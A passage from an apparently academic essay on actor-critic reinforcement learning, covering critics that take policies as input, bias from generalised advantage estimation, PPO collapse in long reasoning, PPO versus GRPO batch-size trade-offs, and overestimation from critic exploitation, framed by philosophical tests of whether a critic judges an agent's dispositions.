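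A critic with only 8 billion parameters did much better after training on the actor's actual results. Its error was then 0.058 without an explicit description of the actor and 0.051 with one. Some of the improvement from training may reflect general practice at estimating probabilities. Still, the critic seems to have learned most of what it needed about the actor from the actor's results, and the description added a little.

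### Critics that take the policy as input

Other researchers have given the critic the policy itself as input. Harb and colleagues observe that expected return is a function of the policy's parameters, J(θ), and that a neural network can learn this function. They generate many policies, run each one in the environment, record the returns, and train a network to predict the return from the policy. This policy evaluation network doesn't need the state as input because it estimates how well the policy will do over a whole episode.

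Representing a policy is difficult because a list of all its parameters is very long and hides how the layers of the network work together. Harb and colleagues instead feed the policy a small set of artificial "probing states" and record its response to each. These responses form a "fingerprint" of the policy, from which the evaluation network learns to predict the return. The evaluation network also learns which probing states are the most informative.

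A trained evaluator can be used to improve a policy without further experience, by repeatedly changing θ in the direction that raises the predicted return. Harb and colleagues tried this on Cart Pole, a modern version of the pole-balancing task. They generated 1,000 random policies and trained the evaluator only on those with an average return of 30 or less, out of a possible 100. For simple linear policies, the method led to returns of about 70. For policies with a hidden layer, an evaluator that received the raw parameters failed, while one that used fingerprints from 20 probing states led to near-optimal policies from every starting point.

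Faccio, Kirsch and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Parameter-Based Value Functions*, extended the idea to three kinds of critic that take the policy's raw parameters as input: V(θ) for a whole episode, V(s,θ) for a state and Q(s,a,θ) for an action. In one experiment, they trained a simulated swimmer for 100,000 time steps, froze the critic, and then trained five new random policies only by following the critic's gradient. The new policies reached an average return of 297, compared with 225 for the best policy the critic had learned from. With deep policies they got similar results only in the simplest environments, and in a task called Reacher all their critics failed.

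A later paper, *General Policy Evaluation and Improvement by Learning to Identify Few But Crucial States* (Faccio, Ramesh and colleagues, 2022), combined the two methods. It compares the evaluator to a teacher who learns both which questions to ask students and how to mark the answers. Surprisingly few answers were enough to copy the behaviour of a near-optimal policy, namely what that policy did in three learned states for the swimmer and in five for Hopper, a one-legged robot.

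A fingerprint is close to the ordinary idea of a disposition because it records what the agent would do in certain situations. It also leaves out differences that don't affect behaviour. *Goal-Conditioned Generators of Deep Policies* (2022) explains that many settings of a network's weights produce exactly the same outputs and so have the same fingerprint. A critic that works from fingerprints therefore judges the agent's tendencies, regardless of which weights produce them. These critics do better than ordinary ones on test 1.

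A critic that accepts any policy as input is not tied to one agent. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026) built such a critic for language models in *V0*. It estimates a model's chance of answering a new prompt correctly from a record of which earlier prompts that model answered correctly. They tested it on three models during training, measuring how well it ranked the prompts a model would solve above those it would fail (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). In the first pass through the training data, it scored 0.88 to 0.89, compared with 0.64 to 0.73 for a conventional critic. Over all passes, the gap was much smaller (0.88 to 0.91 against 0.83 to 0.90), as one would expect if a conventional critic learns about the policy from its data but needs time to do so.

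Zhang and colleagues also found that such a critic can reduce its error by learning which models are generally strong and ignoring the prompt, so they added a training objective that rewards it for ranking prompts correctly within a single model's record. They propose using V0 after training as well, to send each user's request to the model that offers the best balance of cost and expected success. In that role the critic evaluates many models and is not part of any of them.

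### Separate networks and shared networks

In many actor-critic systems, the actor and the critic are separate neural networks. In others, they share the first layers, which turn raw observations into features, and only the last layers differ. Sharing layers might seem to make the critic more a part of the agent, as test 2 requires.

Keeping the actor and critic separate has a practical advantage. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that sharing features between them saves computation, but that the two may need different features. If the critic's training objective dominates, the shared features may predict value well but be of little use for choosing actions. If the actor's objective dominates, the critic may become inaccurate.

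*Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe and colleagues, 2025) illustrates how an actor and its critic can need different information. In its example, an agent inspects parts on an assembly line and accepts or rejects each one, and accepting a defective part ends the episode. The agent can act well knowing only whether the current part is defective. The critic, however, needs to know how many parts are left in order to predict the return of an agent that acts well. A perfect set of features for the critic could therefore leave out whether the current part is defective.

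They then compared shared and separate networks on Procgen, a set of 16 video games with randomly generated levels. With separate networks, the critic's features contained 35% more information about which level the agent was in than shared features did, and the actor's contained 20% less. The actor's features also carried more information about which action the agent had just taken. Specialising improved performance, since agents with separate networks outperformed agents with a shared network that had four times as many parameters.

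A critic can influence what an agent learns from by changing how the agent acts. After Garcin and colleagues separated the actor and critic networks, the actor's features contained 37% more information about value than the shared features had, even though nothing rewarded the actor for representing value. The critic could now influence the actor only through the advantages. Either the actor had become better at extracting value information, or the policy had shifted toward situations that contain more of it. The evidence supported the second explanation, which meant that the critic's estimates had changed what the agent did and therefore what both networks learned from. Garcin and colleagues found that this influence usually made performance worse.

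Shared parameters are therefore a poor measure of whether the critic belongs to the agent. A critic in its own network can still be closely tied to the actor, because it learns only from this actor's experience and its estimates shape what the actor does next. Both arrangements therefore pass test 2 if "the agent" means the whole learning system, as Barto also defined it. This definition matters in practice because an actor deployed without its critic no longer contains anything that evaluates its tendencies.

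### Training a model to judge its own candidates

A single language model can both choose actions and compare them. In *Agentic Critical Training*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models to do both in three text-based environments: household tasks (ALFWorld), online shopping (WebShop) and simple science experiments (ScienceWorld). They started with expert demonstrations from people or specialised programs. At each step, they had the untrained model propose an action and discarded the proposal if it matched the expert's. Otherwise, they showed the model both actions in random order and asked it to reason about which was better.

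The model received a reward of 1 for choosing the expert's action and, in two of the environments, 0.1 for choosing a different but possible action. It received a penalty of 0.5 for an answer in the wrong format and no reward for the reasoning itself. This stage used GRPO, which has no learned critic in the usual sense. Afterwards the model learned to imitate the expert's actions, and in some runs it then went through ordinary reinforcement learning.

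Practice at judging improved the models' later actions. Averaged over the three environments and two models, it added 5.85 percentage points to the results of imitation alone, and 4.12 points when reinforcement learning followed. With Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, the average score on ScienceWorld rose from 21.94 to 32.85. With more imitation training instead, the score was 22.01, so the extra training time does not explain the gain. But on WebShop, judging beat additional imitation by only 0.6 points, which is less than the variation between runs.

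After the judging stage alone, Qwen3-8B completed 62% of the familiar household tasks, compared with 86% for a model trained only by imitation, so judging well did not ensure acting well. Liu and colleagues also tested how easily an argument could mislead the judge. When they inserted plausible reasoning for the wrong action, the original model chose correctly in only 2% of cases and the trained model in 51%. Without that reasoning, the trained model was right in 87% of cases. Training made the model more resistant, but the misleading reasoning came from the experimenters, whereas test 4 concerns the model's own tendencies.

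Agentic Critical Training is the clearest case of a judge that is part of the agent, since the same parameters produce the judgement and the action. *The Lighthouse of Language* (2025) instead uses a separate critic model to grade the agent's candidate actions and suggest improvements, which is closer to Ruth's relationship with her doctor. But even in Agentic Critical Training, the model judges its own tendencies only in a limited sense, because the rejected candidates come from the model as it was before training. Liu and colleagues also trained the smaller Qwen3-4B on candidates from Qwen3-8B, so it learned by judging another model's proposals.

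Agentic Critical Training also differs in how it uses the model's judgements. A critic's estimate is part of the update that strengthens or weakens an action, whereas here the judgement is itself the action that the reward strengthens or weakens. The model's other behaviour improves because it depends on the same parameters.

The model's judgment counts as correct when it prefers the expert's action. Liu and colleagues assume that expert actions are better on average than the untrained model's proposals, which is reasonable given how much worse the untrained model performs. But suppose the expert looks for a mug in the left-hand cupboard first and the model proposes the right-hand one, when nothing indicates where the mug is. Both proposals are equally sensible, yet the model earns 1 for endorsing the expert's and 0.1 for endorsing its own. Even if the model's proposal were better than the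 expert's, preferring it would count as a mistake.

### What the exact critic gets from the reward

For an exact critic, the dependence on an outside standard can be written as an equation. Take a fixed policy and number the states. Let r be a column of numbers giving the expected immediate reward in each state, averaged over the actions the policy might choose. Let P be the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the probability of going from state i to state j in one step under the policy. A row sums to less than 1 if the episode may end there. The consistency condition for values then becomes

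V = r + γPV

Moving the last term to the left gives (I − γP)V = r, where I is the identity matrix, and therefore

V = (I − γP)⁻¹ r

The inverse exists if γ is less than 1, because it equals the sum I + γP + γ²P² + …, whose terms shrink toward zero. Its entry in row i and column j is the expected number of visits to state j by an agent that starts in state i, with later visits discounted. The value of a starting state is therefore the expected discounted number of visits to each state, multiplied by the reward there and added up over all states.

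In the two-step version of the safe/risky example, suppose the agent leaves the first state with a reward of 1.5 half the time and otherwise moves to the second, where it picks the risky option a quarter of the time. The expected immediate rewards in the two states are 0.75 and 1.25. The only non-zero entry in P is the 0.5 probability of moving from the first state to the second. With a discount factor of 0.9, that gives 0.45 expected discounted visits to the second state, so the value of the first state is 0.75 + 0.45 × 1.25 = 1.3125.

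The matrix describes what will happen, and only r specifies how good or bad it is. For a fixed policy, V is linear in the reward, so doubling every reward doubles every value, and reversing the sign of every reward reverses the sign of every value, action value and advantage.

| Quantity | Original reward | Negated reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average payment for safe / risky | 1 / 2 | −1 / −2 |
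| V of the safe/risky choice | 1.25 | −1.25 |
| Advantage of safe | −0.25 | +0.25 |
| Advantage of risky | +0.75 | −0.75 |
| Advantage of leaving with the first payment | +0.1875 | −0.1875 |
| Advantage of entering the choice | −0.1875 | +0.1875 |

The same holds while the critic is still learning. If the reward and all the estimates change sign, the TD error becomes −r − γV(s′) + V(s), which is −δ. If a critic keeps its estimates in a table and starts them at zero, then on the same experience with the reward negated, every estimate would be the negative of its original value at each step. The actor would then learn to prefer safe instead of risky.

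The critic makes no errors under either the original reward or the negated one. It predicts the same visits to the same states in both cases, and has no information that could show the negated reward to be wrong. An ideal critic cannot disagree with the reward without being wrong about the return. A real critic can deviate from the reward by mistake, but further training works to correct every deviation.

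The agent therefore fails test 5, because actor-critic learning changes the critic's estimates and the policy but never the reward or the discount factor. Giving the critic the policy as an input makes no difference, since J(θ) is an average of V over the possible starting states and depends on the reward in the same way. A language model in Agentic Critical Training starts with much knowledge from earlier training, so negating the reward would not produce an exact mirror image. But the model would presumably learn to reject the expert's choice if it were rewarded for doing so. A later section covers some newer methods that let a system adjust the target it learns from.

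### Does it matter where a standard came from?

It may seem unfair to hold the outside origin of its standard against the critic, since nobody chose the signals that shaped human judgement either. Evolution made sugar pleasant and burns painful, and parents approve of some things and scold children for others. Barto's fixed critic is supposed to represent this kind of signal in an animal. Ruth had no part in the histories behind her pleasure in smoking and her fear of lung cancer, so her standard is also disqualified if an outside origin disqualifies the critic's.

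That argument is a sound reply to anyone who dismisses the critic just because a programmer wrote its reward function. But test 5 is whether the agent can now depart from its standard, which is a separate question from where the standard came from. Ruth may have learned from her mother that smoking is shameful and later decide that shame has nothing to do with it. Conversely, a program could generate its own reward function at random and then lock it permanently. The program would then be unable to revise a standard it had produced itself.

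Ruth seems able to judge against at least one of the signals that shaped her. Nicotine is rewarding, so a critic that learned only from its effects would give a high value to lighting a cigarette. Ruth feels the pull of that reward but still judges that she should quit.

A defender of the critic can answer that Ruth is only setting one signal against others. Suppose the reward is the sum of a pleasure term and a health term. Values are linear in the reward, so the critic's estimate is the sum of a pleasure value and a health value. If smoking has an advantage of +1 for pleasure and −3 for health, the total is −2, and the critic's estimate counts against smoking despite the pleasure, just as Ruth's judgment does. This is a good answer, because passing test 5 doesn't require Ruth or the critic to judge from outside all their standards.

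Ruth's standard differs from the critic's in how its weights can change. When she notices that she cares more about being free of the habit than about the extra years, one part of her standard gives her a reason to change how much another part counts. In the critic's sum, the reward sets the weights on pleasure and health, so even a very bad forecast for health can't make health count for more.

The defender can also argue that the critic does revise something like a standard, because V(s′) helps determine which actions the actor learns to repeat, and V changes with experience. Perhaps Ruth's explicit values are like V, and a deeper signal that she can't change is like r. When she moved from counting years to valuing freedom, she would then have been improving her forecast of how satisfying each kind of life would be, as measured by that deeper signal. Similarly, learning that low-tar cigarettes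 are harmful too would change what she thinks of a brand without changing what she wants.

Nobody has shown whether human beings have a fixed signal of this kind behind all their values. If they do, people may also fail test 5 at that level, and the contrast between Ruth and the critic would be smaller than it looks. The critic would fail either way. With a fixed reward, its estimates change only when its forecast of that reward changes, so an agent that judges its tendencies only by those estimates cannot conclude that the reward is the wrong thing to pursue.

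## How does a biased critic change what is reinforced?

The previous section described a critic that made no errors, but real critics make many, and the actor still learns from their estimates. A critic whose errors strengthen the wrong tendencies would fail Test 4, which requires a judge that can be right where a disposition is wrong. The harm an error does depends on how the estimate enters the actor's update. Some errors cancel completely, while others make the worse of two actions more likely.

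### Errors that cancel

The first section showed that subtracting a baseline b(s) from the return leaves the expected update in a state unchanged. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, prove a more general version that covers whole episodes. Let the update at some step be Â∇ln π(a|s), where the estimated advantage is Â = Q̂ − b. Q̂ may depend on anything that happens later in the episode, as long as its average for a given state and action is the true Q(s,a). The observed return meets this condition. The baseline b may depend on anything that happened before the agent chose a. The expected update then has two parts:

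E[Q̂∇ln π(a|s)] − E[b∇ln π(a|s)]

Given everything that happened before the action was chosen, b is a constant, so the term with b averages to zero because the action probabilities always sum to 1. This holds for every history, so the term also averages to zero across all histories. In the other term, averaging over everything that follows the action turns Q̂ into Q(s,a), which gives the true policy gradient.

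The proof does not require b to be accurate. A critic used only as a baseline could be wrong by a factor of ten in every state, and the expected update would be the same.

The result applies to a fresh batch of experience from the current policy. PPO uses each batch for several small updates, and after the first one its clip can make the baseline matter, because the clip treats positive and negative advantages differently. GRPO departs from the condition in another way, since the group average includes the reward of the very response it is compared with. Wei and colleagues show that this is harmless. In a group of G responses it multiplies the expected update by 1 − 1/G, which shortens the step but keeps its direction. (Dividing by the standard deviation does affect the direction, because it changes how much each prompt counts.)

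The cancellation creates a difficulty for test 3, which requires the verdict to change the agent's dispositions. On average, policy updates are the same with a baseline as without one, and the baseline only reduces their noise. But noise can determine whether an agent learns much at all. *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) tested learned baselines on simulated walking and hopping robots. With about 2,000 state-action pairs per update, which was typical at the time, the baseline reduced the variance of the estimated gradient only a little. Yet agents trained without a baseline earned almost ten times less reward. The critic therefore had a large effect on what the agents learned to do over a whole run, although its expected contribution to each update was close to zero.

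### Why an exact critic changes nothing either

Bootstrapping puts the critic's estimates of later states into Q̂, and the proof about b no longer covers them. An exact critic still leaves the expected update unchanged, even with generalised advantage estimation (GAE), which Schulman and colleagues write as

Â = δ₀ + γλδ₁ + (γλ)²δ₂ + …

Here δ₀ is the TD error for the current action, and δ₁, δ₂ and so on are those for the following steps. The formula equals the weighted mixture of k-step estimates in the first section but is easier to compute. With λ = 0, only δ₀ remains. With λ = 1, the critic's estimates of later states cancel, leaving it only as a baseline, because each estimate appears with a plus sign in one TD error and a minus sign in the next.

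If the critic is exact, the expected value of δ₀ is A(s,a), as the first section showed. The expected value of δ₁ is the average advantage in the next state over the actions the policy might choose there, which is zero. The expected value of every later TD error is also zero for the same reason, so the expected value of Â is A(s,a) for any λ.

So an exact critic gives the actor the same expected update that observed returns would give, and a critic can change that update only through its errors. An exact critic is still useful because it lets the actor learn from a single step what it would otherwise have to learn from many complete episodes. Similarly, if Ruth correctly judges that smoking will damage her lungs, she knows now what another twenty years of smoking would teach her.

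### How errors reach the actor

Suppose an episode starts with a choice between actions a and b, each with a probability of 0.5. Neither action gives an immediate reward. The episode then has one more step, in which the agent receives a reward of 2 if it chose a or 1 if it chose b. Without discounting, the state after a has a true value of 2, the state after b has a true value of 1, and the starting state has a true value of 1.5 under this policy. The critic's estimates for these states are 0.5, 1.5 and 1, respectively.

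| Quantity | After action a | After action b |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TD error at the choice, δ₀ | 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 | 1.5 − 1 = +0.5 |
| TD error at the payment, δ₁ | 2 − 0.5 = +1.5 | 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 |
| GAE advantage, δ₀ + λδ₁ | −0.5 + 1.5λ | 0.5 − 0.5λ |
| With λ = 0 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| With λ = 0.5 | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| With λ = 0.95 | +0.925 | +0.025 |
| With λ = 1 | +1 | 0 |

If λ is below 0.5, the algorithm favours b, the worse action. For an actor that stores preferences and applies the softmax rule, the average change in the preference for a, in units of the step size, is 0.25 × (2λ − 1). With λ = 1 this is +0.25, the correct value. With λ = 0 it is −0.25, so the actor moves just as fast in the wrong direction. Collecting more episodes before each update would only give a more precise estimate of the wrong direction. In this example the critic fails even the easier half of test 4, because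 its verdict goes against a when the agent ought to choose a more often.

A general formula shows which errors matter. Let e be the critic's error in a state, meaning its estimate minus the true value. Substituting the true value plus e into the GAE formula and collecting terms gives the resulting error in Â:

−e(s₀) + γ(1 − λ)[e(s₁) + γλe(s₂) + (γλ)²e(s₃) + …]

where s₀ is the present state and s₁, s₂ and so on are the states that follow. The error in the present state acts as a baseline and has no effect on average, which is why it did not matter that the critic rated the starting state 1 instead of 1.5. The factor 1 − λ scales down all the other errors. Even when λ is low, these errors mislead the actor only if they differ between actions. A critic that overrated the states after a and b by the same amount would still lead the actor to prefer a.

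An error that is the same in every state still matters when an action can end the episode. The algorithm counts the value after the end of an episode as zero, so the overestimate isn't added to the estimated return of an action that ends it. A critic that overrates every state equally therefore pushes the actor toward actions that keep the episode going.

Training also corrects the critic. If each visit moves its estimate a tenth of the way toward the observed payment, the critic ranks the two states correctly after seven visits to each. With λ = 0, though, the actor spends that time moving away from a. Visits to the underrated state become rarer, and its estimate improves more slowly. (The next section examines errors that the actor seeks out because the critic overrates an action.)

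### Estimates that are wrong but harmless

A critic can be inaccurate and still add no bias, even if its estimates replace the observed return entirely. Schulman and colleagues trace the idea to the researchers Vijay Konda and John Tsitsiklis. A policy has a limited number of parameters, so it can respond only to some of the differences between actions, and the policy gradient depends only on those. Let the critic have the form

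Q̂(s,a) = w·∇ln π(a|s)

where w is a list of weights, one for each of the policy's parameters. The components of ∇ln π(a|s) are known as compatible features. Let w also minimise the average squared difference between Q̂ and the true Q over the states and actions that the current policy visits. At the minimum, the derivative of this average with respect to w is zero, which means that

E[(Q(s,a) − Q̂(s,a))∇ln π(a|s)] = 0

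The left-hand side is the true policy gradient minus the gradient that the algorithm computes from Q̂. These two gradients are equal, even if Q̂ has other errors.

In the choice between a and b, a critic of this kind can only assign some number to a and its negative to b. The true action values are 2 and 1, and the best fit is +0.5 and −0.5, so both estimates are 1.5 too low. Because the errors are equal, the difference of 1 between the actions is correct, and so is the actor's update. By the same reasoning, to pass test 4 a judge needs to be right about the differences between tendencies the agent can act on, but it doesn't need an accurate view of how well life will go.

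The condition is hard to meet because the weights w must fit the true action values of the current policy, and they stop fitting as soon as the policy changes. The weights can be trained on observed returns instead of the true values, but the returns are noisy, which makes w noisy too. Ordinary neural-network critics also lack the required form. Schulman and colleagues add that the theory does not show how to use the order of events to get better advantage estimates, which was the purpose of GAE.

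### Where the errors come from

Bootstrapping is one source of error, because the critic's training target includes its own earlier estimates. Ilyas and colleagues tested how much this mattered by evaluating value networks on data they had not trained on. The networks predicted their training target with small, stable errors. But on one of the walking tasks, their estimates differed from the true values by about 50%, because the target itself was far from the true value function.

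Critics also lag behind the policy. In the safe/risky case, a critic needed about 22 episodes to close most of the gap after the policy changed abruptly. Updating the critic before the actor would reduce the lag but could shrink the TD errors the actor learns from. In the extreme case Schulman and colleagues describe, the critic fits the latest batch so closely that every TD error in it becomes zero, and the actor learns nothing from the batch. They therefore update the actor with the old critic and train the critic afterwards.

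A third cause is that the network may be unable to represent the value function. A standard critic for a language model reads the text so far and outputs a number in a single pass. Shan and colleagues cite theoretical results showing that computing a value can be as hard as any problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time. Most complexity theorists believe that a transformer with a fixed number of layers cannot solve problems this hard in one pass, however wide its layers are. It can solve them if it writes out intermediate steps. The hard cases in these proofs are artificial, so the proofs do not show that judging a half-finished solution to a mathematics problem is this hard.

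The experiments are more direct evidence. Shan and colleagues froze an actor with 8 billion parameters and trained standard critics with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to predict its chance of success, repeating the training ten times for each size. The larger critics were hardly more accurate than the smaller ones, and the results varied a lot between repetitions. They then trained generative critics, which reason in writing before rating the chance of success as a whole number from 0 to 10, and rewarded them more the closer the rating was to the actual outcome. The generative critics had smaller errors than the standard critics at every size. Their accuracy also improved with size, and their results varied less between repetitions.

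Since only differences between actions affect the actor's expected update, a critic's ability to rank candidates matters more than its average error. The standard critic ranked candidates only somewhat better than chance. Given two possible next passages, it picked the better one 60% of the time, while the generative critic did so 71% of the time. With eight candidates, where guessing would succeed 12.5% of the time, the standard critic succeeded 20% of the time and the generative critic 33%.

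Better estimates modestly improved the actor. The average score on six mathematics benchmarks was 51.9% with the generative critic, 50.4% with a standard critic and 50.2% with GRPO, although GRPO scored about a point higher on one of them, the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). Each training iteration with the generative critic used about 2.1 times as much compute as one with standard PPO, but Shan and colleagues found that it needed fewer iterations to reach a given score.

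They also argue that value estimates work as baselines and so leave the training objective unchanged in expectation, even if the critic is imperfect. This is correct when λ = 1, but with a lower λ an imperfect critic can reverse the expected update, as the example of a and b shows.

### A critic that made answers shorter

A badly initialised critic can ruin a good policy before the critic has time to learn. Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) found this in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* when they used PPO to train a 32-billion-parameter language model on difficult mathematics problems. The model had already learned to write long chains of reasoning before answering. Soon after PPO training began, its responses became much shorter and its scores fell. The reward came from a program that checked only the final answer, so the reward itself did not favour shorter responses.

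Yuan and colleagues traced the collapse to the common practice of starting the critic as a copy of a reward model, a network that scores finished responses. The reward model had never learned to score unfinished responses, and it gave lower scores to those that broke off earlier. The critic's estimates therefore rose as a response went on, which produced positive TD errors at successive steps. GAE adds these errors up, so it inflated the advantages of tokens near the beginning the most.

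If every token that the model might have written at some point received the same undeserved bonus, the bonus would cancel out, as a baseline does. To change what was reinforced, the bias must have favoured some tokens over others, probably those that made the response look closer to finished, since they led to states that the critic rated more highly.

The same study found a second problem, in how the critic learns. With λ = 0.95, only 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, of the final reward reaches the training target 100 tokens earlier. In a response of several thousand tokens, the critic's targets for the opening tokens therefore consist almost entirely of its own estimates.

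Yuan and colleagues made two changes. Before training the actor, they froze it and trained the critic on the outcomes of its responses. During training they set λ = 1 for the critic's targets, so that it always learned from the actual result, and kept a lower λ for the actor's advantages. With responses limited to about 8,000 tokens, these changes raised the score on AIME problems from 5.6% to 41.9%, compared with 35.8% for GRPO. (The larger improvement in their introduction, from 5.6% to 49.0%, compares runs with different length limits.)

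They also claim that the actor can use an arbitrary value function in GAE without adding bias. Their derivation legitimately removes the baseline term, but the remaining multi-step returns still contain the critic's estimates whenever λ is below 1. The collapse they saw under PPO is a good reason to doubt the claim, which also contradicts the analysis by Schulman and colleagues.

*VAPO* (2025), from the Chinese company ByteDance, keeps both repairs and lets the actor's λ depend on the length l of the response:

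λ = 1 − 1/(αl)

where α is a constant that the developers choose. With α = 0.5, λ is 0.98 for a response of 100 tokens and 0.9998 for one of 10,000, so long responses no longer lose sight of the final reward. (A later section covers methods that learn λ during training instead of following a fixed rule.) The full method scored 60.4 on the 2024 AIME, over 10 points above DAPO, a critic-free method. It also changed the clipping range, gave tokens in long responses more weight and added extra training on correct answers, so the critic may deserve only part of the credit. *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of VAPO* (2025) still lists the accuracy of the value function among the method's open problems.

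### How much bias is worth accepting

Setting λ = 1 for the actor would remove the bias from bootstrapping, but it often doesn't give the best results. When Yuan and colleagues kept λ = 1 for the critic's targets and varied the actor's λ, the AIME score was 34.3% with λ = 0.9, 41.3% with 0.95, 41.9% with 0.99 and 29.4% with 1. A decade earlier, Schulman and colleagues had found a similar pattern when they taught a simulated two-legged robot to walk. The best results came with λ between 0.96 and 0.99, while λ = 0 introduced too much bias for good performance. When the robot had to learn to stand up, 0.96 and 1 worked about equally well.

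These results reflect a trade-off between bias and noise. More experience averages out the noise but does not reduce the bias. Schulman and colleagues warn that, even with unlimited experience, bias can lead training to a policy that small changes could still improve. A biased critic should therefore be most useful when experience is scarce. Wei and colleagues tested this by comparing PPO with GRPO, using the same actor objective for both, in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models.

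Their analysis describes a method's gradient estimates by two numbers. The alignment c is the cosine of the angle between the method's average update and the true policy gradient. It is 1 if the directions agree and 0 if they are at right angles. The noise scale ν is the variance of the update from a single episode, divided by the squared length of the average update. For a batch of B episodes, the expected cosine between the actual update and the true gradient is then roughly

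c / √(1 + ν/B)

A larger batch reduces ν/B, but no batch can raise the result above c.

As an invented example, suppose PPO has c = 0.8 and ν = 100, while GRPO has c = 1 and ν = 400. With 16 episodes per batch, the expected cosine is about 0.30 for PPO and 0.20 for GRPO. With 1,024 episodes, it is 0.76 for PPO and 0.85 for GRPO. The two are equal at about 433 episodes. In smaller batches, PPO's biased critic gives the actor a better update direction on average, because the critic's errors lower the cosine less than GRPO's extra noise does.

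Wei and colleagues looked for such crossovers in mathematics, in computer tasks that a language model carries out by typing terminal commands, and in two simulated control tasks. In Pendulum, the agent has to swing up a pole and balance it, and in HalfCheetah, it has to make a two-legged robot run. PPO used VAPO's rule for λ with three values of α. At the start of a long episode, the observed return has a weight of about 0.00005 in the advantage estimate when α = 0.1, 0.14 when α = 0.5, and 0.51 when α = 1.5. The critic's estimates make up the rest. In the table, "GRPO from 256" means GRPO was clearly ahead with 256 episodes per batch and with every larger batch tested. "Level from 256" means PPO was no longer ahead from that size on, and the methods tied at the largest size.

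| Task | α = 0.1 (relies most on critic) | α = 0.5 | α = 1.5 (relies least on critic) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pendulum, 5 actions | GRPO from 4 | GRPO from 4 | GRPO from 4 |
| Pendulum, 25 actions | GRPO from 256 | GRPO from 1,024 | GRPO from 1,024 |
| Pendulum, 200 actions | GRPO from 65,536 | Level from 65,536 | Level from 65,536 |
| HalfCheetah, 5 actions | GRPO from 16 | GRPO from 16 | GRPO from 16 |
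| HalfCheetah, 25 actions | GRPO from 4,096 | Level from 16,384 | PPO ahead at largest size |
| HalfCheetah, 200 actions | Level from 256 | PPO ahead at largest size | PPO ahead at largest size |
| Mathematics | GRPO from 1,024 | Level from 1,024 | Level from 256 |
| Terminal tasks | Not tested | Level from 2,048 | Level from 2,048 |

The results mostly fit the analysis. PPO usually led with small batches, and GRPO caught up as they grew. GRPO overtook PPO more often when PPO relied heavily on the critic. Longer episodes delayed the crossover, which makes sense because a single final reward is then the only feedback for more decisions. In the control tasks, PPO scored almost the same with λ = 1 as with α = 1.5. Yuan and colleagues saw a sharp drop at λ = 1, so the benefit of a little bootstrapping seems to depend on the task.

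With language models, the differences in performance were small, but they could affect how much computing time was needed. On mathematics, the best version of PPO led by 1.9 to 2.7 percentage points with batches of 4 and 16. On terminal tasks, PPO led by up to 5.9 points with batches of 128 and 512, and all methods were within 0.6 points of each other at 2,048. PPO with batches of 128 matched GRPO with batches of 512 using about a quarter of the computing time (91 GPU-hours instead of 342). At the largest batch size, GRPO matched PPO with 18% to 29% less computing time.

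Wei and colleagues also measured gradients in the control tasks, using about two million episodes to estimate the true direction at each checkpoint. In HalfCheetah, every version of PPO was less aligned with the true direction than GRPO from update 500 onward, but PPO had the lower noise scale in 66 of 90 comparisons. The PPO version that relied most on its critic also lost more alignment as training continued. GRPO's noise scale rose from 144 with 5 actions per episode to 4,032 with 200, so it needed far larger batches to benefit from its better average direction.

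The table supports only rough conclusions about batch size. The terminal tasks had only one training run per setting, and each of the two language-model settings used a single starting model. Mathematics and terminal tasks also differ in much more than length. The detailed gradient measurements come from small control problems and compare updates at a fixed policy, whereas PPO and GRPO may produce different policies over a full run.

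GRPO has no critic, but its updates may still carry value information. Asadulaev, Ognev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* that when the algorithm computes a transformer's update, the signal passing backward from later tokens to earlier ones approximates how future reward depends on the model's internal state. The exact result requires a smooth approximation of text generation, because choosing a token is a discrete step that blocks part of the signal. Their estimate of the resulting gap is small only when the model is nearly certain of the next token. If they are right, GRPO may assign credit within a response more finely than its single advantage implies, but it still has no separate value estimate to compare with the actual return.

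In a final experiment, Wei and colleagues showed the critic in their mathematics runs the correct answer and a worked solution, both hidden from the actor. A baseline may use such information as long as the current action does not affect it. By the last token of a response, this critic accounted for 97% of the variation in reward, compared with 53% for a critic that saw only what the actor saw. Yet the actors' scores on held-out problems differed by at most 0.9 percentage points at any batch size. The extra accuracy had limited influence on the actor because the two critics were about equally accurate near the start of a response, and because both ran with α = 1.5, where the observed return carries much of the weight.

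## How does the actor exploit the critic's errors?

Training moves the actor toward actions that the critic rates highly, whether they are good or overrated. This selects for overestimates, so the errors that affect the actor are not a random sample of the critic's errors. The harder an algorithm pushes the actor toward high ratings, the more overrated actions the actor selects. This leads to critic exploitation, in which estimated value rises without a matching rise in return.

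### Three worthless actions

Suppose three actions are all truly worth 0, and the critic's estimate of each is off by +1 or −1 with equal chance. Every estimate is correct on average. But the highest of the three is −1 only if all three errors are negative, which happens one time in eight. Otherwise it is +1, so its average is

7/8 × 1 + 1/8 × (−1) = +0.75

An agent that always picks the best-looking action expects 0.75 on average and gets 0.

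*Maxmin Q-learning* points out that having more actions makes it more likely that at least one estimate is high by luck. In this example, the highest estimate averages 0.5 with two actions and 0.998 with ten. Large differences between the actions' true values reduce this overestimation. If one of the three actions were truly worth 3, errors of this size could not change which action looked best, and its estimate would be right on average.

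Ruth would have the same problem if she asked five friends whether an occasional cigarette does any harm and believed the most reassuring answer. Each friend might be as likely to overstate the danger as to understate it, but the most reassuring answer would usually understate it.

### How an overestimate spreads

The first detailed account of this effect in reinforcement learning concerned Q-learning, a method with no separate actor. It learns Q(s,a), acts mostly by picking the action with the highest estimate, and moves each estimate toward

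r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′,a′)

The target contains the highest estimate in the next state, so the selection effect enters the critic's own training. Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, calculated its size for errors spread evenly between −ε and +ε. With n equally good actions in the next state, the target is too high by an average of

γε(n − 1)/(n + 1)

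With five actions, ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the expected overestimate is 0.06. It is smaller if some actions are clearly better than others, and zero if the best action's range of error doesn't overlap with any other's.

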